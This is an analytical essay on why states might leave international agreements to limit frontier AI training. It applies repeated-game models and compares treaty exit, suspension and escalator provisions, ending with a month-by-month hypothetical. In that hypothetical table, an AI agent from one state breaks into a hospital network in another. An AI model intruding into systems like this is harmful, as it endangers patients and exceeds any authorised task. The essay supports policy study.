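The simplest model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two governments have promised to hold back, and in every period (say, a quarter of a year) each decides whether to keep its promise. A government gets T, the *temptation*, when it cheats and the other holds back. Both get R, the *reward*, when both hold back, and P, the *punishment*, when neither does. T is larger than R, which is larger than P, so each government would gain from cheating in any single period, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race.

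The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. A δ of 0.9 means a payoff next quarter is worth 90 per cent as much as the same payoff today. δ is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods in which a cheat collects T before the other side notices and responds.

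Suppose the response is permanent, so that one breach ends the restraint for good. A government that keeps its promise gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A cheat gets T for L periods and P in every period after that, worth [T(1−δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1−δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The agreement therefore holds only if payoffs at the moment when retaliation begins still count for at least half as much as payoffs today. The longer the lag, the more patient both governments must be:

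| Detection lag, in quarters | Discount factor needed per quarter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Slow detection weakens an agreement because a cheating party gains more before the others retaliate and gives less weight to retaliation that comes later.

A rare but large temptation can be just as damaging. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, derive the same condition for a lag of one period, but let the temptation vary as domestic pressures on governments change. Under permanent retaliation, the agreement must withstand the largest temptation that could arise. If T is usually 5 but can reach 9, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75, however rarely T reaches 9.

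Laboratory evidence supports the intuition that cooperation is less stable when the threshold is higher, even if the players are patient enough to meet it. The evidence comes from Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, which reports experiments on pairs of competing sellers who could tacitly keep prices high. In standard theory, by contrast, only meeting the threshold matters, so if it is 0.84, a government with a δ of 0.85 is as reliable as one with 0.99. Because slow detection raises the threshold, it may weaken cooperation well before the formula predicts collapse.

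### Retaliating against a breach that may not have happened

Permanent retaliation is the strongest deterrent in this model, but it is dangerous if governments can misread each other. A data centre that draws unusual amounts of power may be hosting a prohibited training run or an ordinary commercial service. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, call this problem misperception. They distinguish it from mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's aims or capabilities, and from misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the rival believes. In their repeated version of the security dilemma, where steps one state takes for its own safety alarm another, conflict can spiral, persist or come in cycles.

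Suppose neither government ever cheats, but each quarter there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them wrongly concludes the other has. If retaliation is permanent, the agreement has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the governments instead retaliate for two quarters and then stop, they both show restraint about 91 per cent of the time and can continue like that indefinitely.

A short punishment deters less. With the payoffs above and a lag of one quarter, a two-quarter punishment deters cheating only if δ is at least about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for permanent retaliation. Slow detection makes the problem worse. If δ is 0.95, two quarters of punishment are enough when detection takes one quarter, but six are needed when it takes a year. (These figures ignore false alarms.)

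Countries must also punish cheating for longer to sustain an agreement that requires deeper cuts. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment of two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty.

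Downs and colleagues challenged scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that most treaties require states to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway, so states have little to gain by cheating. The CFE ceilings fit this description well, as do nearly all the AI commitments made so far.

According to Rosendorff and Milner's summary, George Downs and David Rocke found that governments facing uncertain domestic politics would choose shorter punishments and accept less cooperation in exchange. This is probably the right tradeoff for an AI agreement with unreliable monitoring, although it limits how demanding the agreement can be.

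Governments can also use better strategies for responding to errors. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares ways of changing tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, so that it handles errors better. After a single error, two tit-for-tat players can keep punishing each other in turn. A *generous* player sometimes leaves a breach unpunished. A *contrite* player that breaks the rule by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrition was even better at quickly restoring cooperation among players that had adapted.

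Contrition requires a government to know it was at fault. If an American or Chinese company exceeded a limit without telling its own government, that government would see the other side's response as unprovoked. Contrition also requires the government to admit the error in public, or at least to the other side, which is easier when the two governments have a private channel.

### Paying for a temporary exit

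A government may also break an agreement openly because domestic pressure has become too strong, but intend to return when the pressure eases. Rosendorff and Milner argue that a treaty should allow for this with an *escape clause*, which lets a party temporarily suspend its obligations without violating the treaty, provided it accepts a visible penalty. The other parties do not retaliate, partly because they may want to use the clause themselves one day.

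The penalty for using an escape clause has to be moderate. If it is too low, governments use the clause whenever it is convenient and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement for good. A moderate penalty leads governments to keep their promises when the temptation to break them is ordinary, and to use the clause and accept the penalty when it is severe. No court has to enforce the penalty, because a government accepts it to keep the others cooperating. The treaty's institution only needs to confirm that the government has done so.

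In the example with an occasional temptation of 9, permanent retaliation could sustain the agreement only with a discount factor of at least 0.75. Suppose that each government faces the larger temptation in one quarter out of ten, that escaping lowers its payoff by 3, and that it gets nothing in a quarter when it alone holds back. The agreement then survives even with a discount factor of 0.7. Each government sometimes gets nothing while the other escapes, but both do better than if the agreement had ended.

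World trade rules offer some support for the idea that the penalty for using an escape clause matters. Governments used the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner. Using it entitled the affected exporters to compensation or retaliation. Anti-dumping duties also protect an industry but carry a lighter penalty, and governments turned to them more than two thousand times after 1970. When governments set up the World Trade Organization, they reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

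Arms treaties have mostly lacked clauses that allow a temporary exit. Rosendorff and Milner found none in the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or most of the SALT agreements. They suggest that arms control exposes leaders to fewer domestic surprises than trade does, because the public and interest groups are less involved. If so, AI looks more like trade. Large companies with a lot of money at stake would press their governments to relax a limit, and a new product or a rival's success could quickly increase that pressure.

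However, a tariff stops protecting an industry once the government removes it, whereas a model trained during a temporary exit still exists afterwards. A state might accept almost any agreed penalty if a few months of unrestricted training gave it a lasting lead. Escape clauses, like countermeasures, therefore suit reporting and inspections better than a cap on training.

### Who has to stay?

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) considers groups of more than two and defines a viable coalition as one whose members gain from holding back even if nobody else does. The smallest such coalition has k members. People outside it gain even more, because they benefit from the coalition's restraint without holding back themselves. The members may resent this but still prefer to continue.

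Schelling describes shipowners who want a lighthouse. They need only enough members to share the cost, and those who refuse to pay do not dim the light. A shared library of safety tests is like the lighthouse, but a cap on training is more like his example of whalers who agree to limit their catch. If enough outsiders hunt freely, the whalers who hold back will not benefit, however many there are.

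Schelling mostly treats the members as equals, but AI powers are very unequal. Suppose five states sign an agreement to hold back, one with a weight of 3 and four with a weight of 1. The weight measures how much a state's restraint is worth to everybody. Every state, inside the agreement or out, gains the total weight of the states that hold back, and each state that holds back also loses 4.5. The table also shows what happens if the loss is 3.5.

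| States that hold back | Total weight | Net gain for each member, cost 4.5 | Net gain for each member, cost 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The large state and three small ones | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The large state and two small ones | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The large state and one small one | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The four small states | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At a cost of 4.5, the remaining members each still gain 1.5 if a small state leaves, so they should continue. If the large state leaves, they each lose 0.5 and should give up. Four members remain in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the weight of the state that left.

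Small states have more reason to leave than the large one. A small state that leaves gets 6 without contributing, compared with 2.5 as a member. If the large state leaves, the agreement collapses and it gets nothing, so it has good reason to stay as long as it foresees the collapse. Small states could keep leaving until only two remained with the large one. Every member would then be essential, and any that left would lose the 0.5 it still gets as a member.

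At a cost of 3.5, the agreement can survive the large state's exit, because the four small states still gain 0.5 each. But the large state now gets 4 outside and only 3.5 inside, so it is better off leaving. Making an agreement able to survive a major member's exit can therefore make that exit more attractive, which is a problem for anyone designing an AI agreement to outlast an American or Chinese departure.

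The example is crude, particularly because all five states give up the same amount by holding back. A state with a leading AI industry would probably give up much more than the others. If it gave up more than 7, it would not benefit from joining even if every other state held back.

### Can the others threaten to stop?

The four remaining states could try to keep a small member in by threatening to abandon the agreement if it left. But if they carried out the threat, each would lose the 1.5 it still gains, and the small state knows this. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, sees this as the central difficulty of environmental treaties. Punishing a state usually hurts the punishers too, and larger offences need larger punishments, which are less credible.

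The repeated game above avoids this problem by assuming that retaliation is automatic. Real governments can renegotiate after a breach and may decide to forgive it. Barrett argues that two parties can still sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough, but that three or more may not be able to. He also notes that a rule against cheating does little if a state can escape it by giving notice and leaving. A treaty that can deter withdrawal will usually deter cheating too, since the most a cheat can do is act as though it had left.

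Barrett therefore concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most. In the table, for example, reducing the cost from 4.5 to 3.5 raises the gain from full membership, but the large state then needs only one partner to make restraint worthwhile, and three states can stay outside without loss. Barrett's earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), reached similarly pessimistic results with two different models.

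Karp and Simon (2012) show that Barrett's result depends on the particular equations used in earlier papers. Under other conditions, a stable coalition can be large even when the potential gains are large, and it can attract more members when restraint is less burdensome. Nobody knows which equations are right for AI, so Barrett's result is a reason to worry but doesn't predict what would happen to an AI agreement.

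McEvoy found that when members have to pay for enforcement, fewer environmental agreements are worth making, but those that form have more members. One reason may be that a higher cost means more states have to take part before anyone benefits, as the table shows. If inspecting data centres is expensive, an AI agreement might similarly need more members from the start.

The most promising way to stop free riding is to deny outsiders some of the benefits. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out, since production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Members of an AI agreement could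 make a similar threat only if they controlled something the departing state needed, and such a threat is much easier to make against a small state than against the United States or China.

### Why frontier AI may be harder

All these models assume that a cheat loses its advantage once the others respond. In AI, the cheat might keep some of that advantage, because a more capable system can help build the next one, or because cheating wins it customers or military advantages that it keeps. In the two-party model, suppose the cheat gets 2 in each period after retaliation begins, instead of 1. The discount factor needed to prevent cheating then rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with a lag of one quarter, and from 0.84 to 0.90 with a lag of four. If the cheat gets at least 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, no discount factor is high enough to prevent cheating.

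Time also matters when a party leaves openly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that the best systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic said this length was doubling roughly every four months, though from 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven. The table shows how much it would grow at each rate during some familiar notice periods.

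| Notice period | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START; Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | INF Treaty | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | Default minimum in the Vienna Convention | 8 times | 3.3 times |

AI capability could therefore double three times during a twelve-month notice period, which gave diplomats plenty of time under older treaties. But concluding from this that the departing state would be far ahead requires several doubtful assumptions.

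A departing state must keep to its obligations until the notice period ends. If it does, the notice period delays its growth and gives the others time to prepare. The table describes a state that stops complying as soon as it announces its exit. Unlike with secret cheating, the others can see this happening and can respond at once if the agreement lets them. If they wait twelve months and then grow at the same rate, they will remain twelve months behind.

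The trend also comes from companies that were free to build what they wanted. A state that had kept to a cap for several years might need time to rebuild its teams and computing capacity, or might advance unusually fast because it had unused methods ready. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems have already reached that level.

The most doubtful step is inferring strategic advantage from the index, because a country's power does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks its AI can complete. A system that can complete tasks eight times as long might add little if armies and businesses take years to use it well, or it might be decisive if it crosses some threshold, such as finding serious flaws in a rival's networks faster than the rival can repair them. Governments can't tell from the index which to expect, and they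 may decide whether to give up on an agreement before they find out.

### Would anyone hold back alone?

In some models of AI competition, restraint collapses even without a breach. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the risk of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's capabilities can also increase it, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skip precautions.

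That last result differs from the repeated game, in which better information shortens the detection lag and makes restraint easier, because the race happens only once and nobody can retaliate after someone wins. If AI development has no single finish line, the repeated game is the better model. Governments that cannot tell which situation they are in might prefer inspections that confirm whether a state is within the limit without revealing how capable its best systems are.

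A government may have reason to hold back alone because racing endangers the developer itself. Suppose that racing risks an accident that would lower the government's payoff from the earlier example by 20. If the chance of an accident is above 10 per cent, the 5 from racing while the rival holds back is worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, the choice depends on how bad it is to be left behind. A government whose payoff from being left behind is 0 should still hold back at any risk above 10 per cent. If that payoff is −5, it should hold back only if the risk is above 30 per cent.

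If the danger is great enough, it makes sense for a government to hold back even if others don't, and doing so requires no treaty or inspectors. But governments may disagree about how great the danger is, and the one that thinks it smallest will be the most willing to race.

When being left behind would mean a loss of 5 and the risk is between 10 and 30 per cent, a government wants to hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this kind of situation. Nearly all governments in the model prefer that nobody arms, but there is a small chance that a rival wants to arm whatever happens. The most nervous governments arm because of that chance, which gives slightly less nervous ones a reason to arm too. Under some conditions, this makes an arms race certain.

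In the same model, talks can make an arms race very unlikely even though nothing the governments say is binding or can be checked, as long as the chance of facing a government determined to race is small enough. This result is one of the better theoretical arguments for dialogues that can't enforce anything. It also suggests why a defection can do so much harm. After one, the others may think it much more likely that they are facing such a government, and talks may no longer reassure them.

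Companies face a similar choice. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the technology while its rivals continue.

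A promise to pause only when well ahead fails when a race is close. If two companies are level and have both made that promise, neither has to stop, even if both think the next model is too dangerous. A promise to pause if the other does would cover that case, but each company would need a way to check that the other had stopped. A government could impose such a check on companies in its own country, but the United States and China would have to agree to one between themselves.

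## Which treaty provisions would keep a frontier-AI agreement in force after an exit?

Treaty drafters can decide how much warning a government must give before leaving and which duties continue without it, though they cannot remove its reasons for leaving. Governments have signed one international treaty on AI, and researchers have drafted several more that would limit the most advanced systems. The exit terms in these texts differ widely.

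### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organization of 46 European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that their use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

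Under Article 35, any party may leave at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the organization's Secretary General. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The final clauses don't provide for suspension or set a minimum membership, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply to both.

The convention's Conference of the Parties looks sturdier than the exit clause. The Secretary General must convene it whenever necessary and whenever a majority of the parties asks, so one government could not end the meetings by failing to propose a date. The Council's existing secretariat would handle administration. Parties from outside the Council, such as the United States if it ratified, would each pay a contribution agreed with the Council's Committee of Ministers. If the United States later left, the secretariat would lose that money but keep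 its staff. However, the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, which would give an uncooperative party some power in the first year.

On 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention was not in force. It needed at least four more ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, to which the EU does not belong. China has not signed. Because it did not help draft the convention, it could join only if every party agreed to invite it.

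Even when in force, the convention would do little to restrain frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. A government could train almost any model without leaving the convention, so its easy exit clause does little harm.

### What the proposed treaties say about leaving

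The most detailed exit rules are in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Governments would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

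The MIRI agreement would last indefinitely. Under Article XV, a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During those twelve months, it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. It would send its monitored chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council had approved, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still be subject to Article XII, which lets parties sabotage, seize or attack AI facilities as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents this "orderly withdrawal" as one of the draft's alternatives to military conflict.

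In effect, a state would have to give up its AI industry to leave, because it would first have to surrender its chips. A small country with one data centre might comply. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so after deciding that its supreme interests required more AI. Either would more likely keep its chips and break the agreement. The Executive Council is another weak point because it needs consensus to amend the agreement or order a surprise inspection. Either founding power could block both if it stopped cooperating but kept its seat.

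*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is more accommodating. It assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training compute and comply mainly out of fear for their reputations. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

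| Text | Duration | Notice | Reasons required | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No end date | 3 to 4 months | None | No clause |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Extraordinary events | None in the withdrawal article |
| Finke's recommendation | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None |

None of the three provides for a party that suspends its participation without withdrawing, as Russia did with New START. Finke also leaves open how the remaining parties should handle a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

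Three other proposals bear on exit less directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would leave disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, so no standing body would rule on whether a state had broken the cap. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require a pause once government AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. A party that opposed a pause would have most reason to leave just before such a finding, so the notice period for withdrawal would need to be longer than the institutes take to reach one. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, would begin with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, which would have to survive five American presidential elections. *Local detours on a narrow path* criticizes the plan for mostly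 abstracting away from political enforcement and incentives.

### Notice and reasons

Finke's four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so parties that gave notice at once could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by historical standards. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

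A short notice period suits a state that wants to leave, but the remaining parties would want enough time to negotiate with it and prepare their own response, which suggests six months or more. The departing state already has its data centres and could start a large training run as soon as it was free. However, a longer notice period also gives a government in a hurry more reason to cheat before the period ends.

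Requiring a state to give its reasons for leaving adds almost no burden, but it would stop almost no state from leaving, since each judges its own supreme interests. It does let the other parties respond to those reasons. If a government says it is leaving because of a foreign data centre, they can offer to raise the limit or to pressure the data centre's owner.

Drafters can also prevent a withdrawal from taking effect at a dangerous moment. Under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is in an armed conflict when its twelve-month notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. An AI treaty might similarly keep a state bound until inspectors finish investigating it. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so nobody knows whether a great power would respect such a clause.

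### Suspending one duty and keeping the rest

By default, a state that suspends a treaty must suspend all of it. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, let a party at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. Two articles continued to bind that party, and the other parties were to consult on what to change among themselves.

An AI treaty could let a party suspend the cap on training for a few months while still reporting its runs and admitting inspectors. Russia did the reverse with New START, promising to keep the limits while ending the checks. For AI, the checks may matter more than the limits, because rivals who know how large a run was don't have to assume the worst. But a lawful way to suspend the cap makes it easier to exceed, and the resulting model still exists when the suspension ends. A government that suspends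 the cap for military reasons is also the least likely to want inspectors.

Splitting a treaty into separate agreements achieves something similar. In a framework convention, states first accept general duties and then join protocols with specific ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) reports that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend this form for AI, with the planned protocols and a timetable listed at the start. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2012 but stayed in its parent treaty, the UN climate convention. However, governments could join an AI framework, take credit for doing so, and never accept the protocol containing the cap.

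### Limits that move with other parties' conduct

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had an *escalator clause*. If shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened a party's security, that party could exceed its limits after telling the others by how much. The others could then build more in proportion. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France used a similar clause in a later treaty to raise the maximum size of battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building.

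An AI escalator would let the remaining parties train up to the level that a suspending party had reached, giving them less reason to abandon the agreement. This makes sense if the cap is meant to keep rivals level, because a higher cap for everyone still does that. But if the parties set the cap where they think loss of control becomes likely, one state's reckless training run does not justify seven others doing the same.

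The limit could depend on evidence about safety instead. Finke compares several conditions, including approval by a council of experts and an absence of AI-related incidents. An absence of incidents is easy to check but easy to manipulate, because anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's preparedness as the most accurate condition, though no specific test for it seems sufficient yet.

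The parties may also have to lower compute limits over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Miotti's draft provides for reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. Lowering limits is politically harder than raising them, since a government already close to leaving may use a lower limit as an excuse to go.

### How few members are too few?

The Genocide Convention of 1948 ends if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen parties. For a cap on AI training, suspension would be better than termination, and the number of remaining parties would be a poor trigger because some members' restraint matters much more than others'. The Paris climate agreement entered into force only after at least 55 parties with an estimated 55 per cent of global emissions had joined. Similarly, a training cap could bind its members only while they held, say, at least half of the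 advanced computing capacity covered at the start.

Such a clause reassures a government that it won't be left holding back almost alone. It may also discourage a large party from leaving, if it can see that its exit would release its rivals. But when the members still bound are just above the threshold, with 51 per cent of capacity for example, a medium-sized state can release all the others from the cap by leaving, and may demand concessions for staying. The pause should therefore cover only the cap and not the reports or meetings, which remain useful however small the group becomes.

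### Expiry or automatic renewal

New START's limits ended on its fixed expiry date, while Russia's suspension was still in effect. Finke nevertheless favours a fixed term, because everyone can tell when five years have passed and governments are used to such terms. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the agreement to lapse will use its last year to prepare for a much larger effort, and that opponents will have a date to lobby around.

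An agreement's default when its term expires matters more than the term's length. Finke's agreement seems to lapse if the parties cannot agree on what comes next, so one government could end it by rejecting every proposal. Finke also suggests a variation in which the consent of a named group of signatories might be enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let a majority of its parties decide on its extension after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

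An AI treaty could renew every two years unless a majority of the parties still complying with it voted to end it. A party that had suspended compliance would then have no say in whether the treaty continued. The Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, let any one party end it for all five. It would have continued past 1936 if no party had given two years' notice, but Japan gave notice in December 1934. Parliaments may, however, refuse to ratify limits on a major industry that renew without their approval.

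### Money, meetings and the incident channel

If the largest member pays a quarter of the secretariat's budget, its exit can cause a crisis, as happened at UNIDO. The Council of Europe addresses this by using an existing organization whose members pay for the core staff. A new body could instead keep a reserve. One year's budget would cover the missing quarter for four years, but governments would have to provide the money in advance. A large state that pays little may also care less about the body and send it weaker staff.

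Miotti puts the hotline for AI emergencies in the treaty, as Article VIII. This is convenient for negotiators because there is only one text to ratify. But a state that left the treaty would also leave the hotline, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Russia kept announcing missile launches after it suspended New START because the 1988 agreement also required it to. Under the staged plan in MIRI's paper, American and Chinese officials would open secure channels well before their countries accepted any limits, so they could easily give those channels a separate legal basis.

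A separate channel lets a state abandon the limits and still receive warnings from the countries that remain in the agreement. Some of those governments will resent this, but they need the departing state's warnings at least as much, because it is running the largest experiments.

### Duties that continue after exit

Under the Energy Charter Treaty, existing foreign investments keep their protection for twenty years after a state withdraws. An AI treaty could impose more modest duties on a former member, such as protecting the confidential data it had received, keeping the records of its past training runs, and leaving monitoring equipment in place for a year. The MIRI draft goes much further by disarming the state before it leaves, and Scher and colleagues say they found no clear precedent for that. They also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China each shut off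 the other's chips permanently. These would be harder to ignore than any treaty clause, but each government would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated crisis.

Trade restrictions are a milder penalty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which an international body would certify countries that meet AI safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A country that left would lose customers. A snapback clause like the one in the Iran deal could make the penalty automatic, for example by restoring old limits on chip exports to a defector unless the other parties voted to keep them lifted. That would hurt a country that imports its chips but do little to one that designs the best ones. Drafters would also need to avoid the weakness of the Iran clause, which let the accuser decide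 whether a breach was serious enough to trigger it.

### Coming back

The United States could return to the Paris Agreement in thirty days because the terms for rejoining were simple. A treaty can make rejoining simple without letting a returning country exempt itself from rules it disliked, as Iceland did with the ban on commercial whaling. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a formal exemption from the ban. The Council of Europe's AI convention mostly prevents this by forbidding nearly all exemptions.

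A state that rejoins an AI treaty will often bring a model it could not have trained as a member. The other members could require it to declare the model and submit it for testing. They might also want to ban the model's use, but a government that would have to delete its best system to rejoin will probably stay out. Letting it keep the model, however, would show other members that a state can gain by leaving.

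### Should leaving be easy?

One argument for easy exit is that it makes weaker states more willing to join. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, argues that founders of international organizations write exit rules because states that expect to lose votes want insurance. In its model, a weak member gains from joining, but the stronger members can later adopt policies that benefit themselves at its expense. If the weak member gains 3 from joining and would lose 5 from a new policy, it is better off outside. If it can leave freely, the stronger members have to keep its loss below 3 to stop it from leaving.

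An exit clause protects a weak member even if nobody uses it, so rare use does not show that it is unimportant. Daßler and colleagues also found that, among organizations created from 1945 to 2014, exit clauses were more common where members could be outvoted than where each had a veto.

The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council amend the agreement without asking other members, so a country like Brazil or South Korea would have good reason to want an easy way out. But it would have to surrender its chips to leave.

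The case against easy exit is that a promise is worth little if a government can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Daßler and colleagues themselves warn that exit clauses may make departures more likely in the long run, and say that Article 50 of the EU treaty probably facilitated Brexit. A state that leaves lawfully also escapes the penalties for a breach, and the others lose their right to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say that if one country leaves to race towards superintelligence, others may follow.

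The two sides are partly thinking of different benefits. Drawing on the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, Daßler and colleagues distinguish benefits that members can keep to themselves from benefits that everyone enjoys. An exit clause undermines cooperation only on the second kind. Shared test results are the first kind, because members can stop sending them to a state that leaves. Restraint in training is the second kind, because if members prevent a disaster, countries outside the treaty are protected just as well. This supports letting states leave the reporting duties easily and the cap more slowly.

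How much slower exit should be is a matter of judgement. Finke argues that a government with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it, especially if only its reputation is at stake. That seems right for the United States and China, which no clause could hold for long. Yet Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI, partly because such clauses have caused disputes. Dropping it would probably just turn lawful exits into unlawful ones. Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal clauses made no significant difference to survival, which also suggests that both supporters and opponents of these clauses expect too much from the wording.

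### A leading party suspends, month by month

Suppose eight states agree to cap each training run at 100 units of compute. State A has 40 per cent of their combined computing capacity, B has 30 per cent, and the other six have 5 per cent each. The agreement has these terms:

- A party may suspend the cap, and only the cap, for up to six months. It must give two months' notice and its reasons, and it has no vote while suspended.
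- If inspectors confirm that a suspended party has exceeded the cap, the others may train up to the same level.
- The cap pauses for everyone if the parties that are bound by it and still admit inspectors have less than half of the original capacity.
- Withdrawal takes six months' notice.
- Members lifted their limits on chip exports to each other when they joined. The limits return thirty days after a party shuts out inspectors, unless two-thirds of the other parties vote against it.
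- The secretariat has a year's budget in reserve, and the incident channel has its own treaty.

| Month | What happens | The cap for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gives notice, citing a huge data centre in a country outside the agreement | 100 |
| 1 | The others offer to raise the cap to 120 for all; A declines | 100 |
| 2 | A's suspension begins; the other seven have 60 per cent of capacity | 100 |
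| 4 | A reports a run of 150 units, and inspectors confirm it | 150 |
| 5 | An AI agent from A breaks into a hospital network in B; A uses the incident channel to warn B | 150 |
| 6 | A withholds its quarter of the budget, and the reserve covers it | 150 |
| 7 | B threatens to suspend as well | 150 |
| 8 | A's six months run out | 150 |

The offer in month 1 is useful even though A declines it, because the refusal makes the others suspect that A wants a lead over them. A cap of 120 might have been enough if A had been worried only about the foreign data centre. Month 7 is the most dangerous point. If B gave notice then, its suspension would begin in month 9. If A had shut out inspectors by then instead of returning, only the six small states, with 30 per cent of capacity, would still count, and the cap would pause for everyone. B can legally match A's run without suspending, which gives it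 a reason to wait for month 8.

In month 8, A must decide whether to return. If it does, it must observe the cap of 150 like everyone else, but it keeps its model and a head start of several months. The agreement has survived, but with a limit 50% higher than before. That is acceptable if the original limit of 100 was a bargaining figure, but alarming if it was a safety margin.

If A gives notice of withdrawal instead, the cap binds it again until month 14. The Council of Europe's clause would have released A by month 4, with no further duty to report. MIRI's would have kept A bound until month 12 and required it to give up its chips.

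A may also do neither, and instead keep training and send the inspectors home. The export limits then return in month 9 unless five of the other seven states vote against their return, but they will not slow A down much if it makes its own chips. B gives its two months' notice, and in month 10 the cap pauses because only the six small states are both bound by it and open to inspectors. No state is limiting its training any more, though the seven other states still owe each other reports and inspections, the secretariat can pay its staff for several more years, and A still has to answer the incident channel.

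## Which checks on AI development keep working without the departing party's cooperation?

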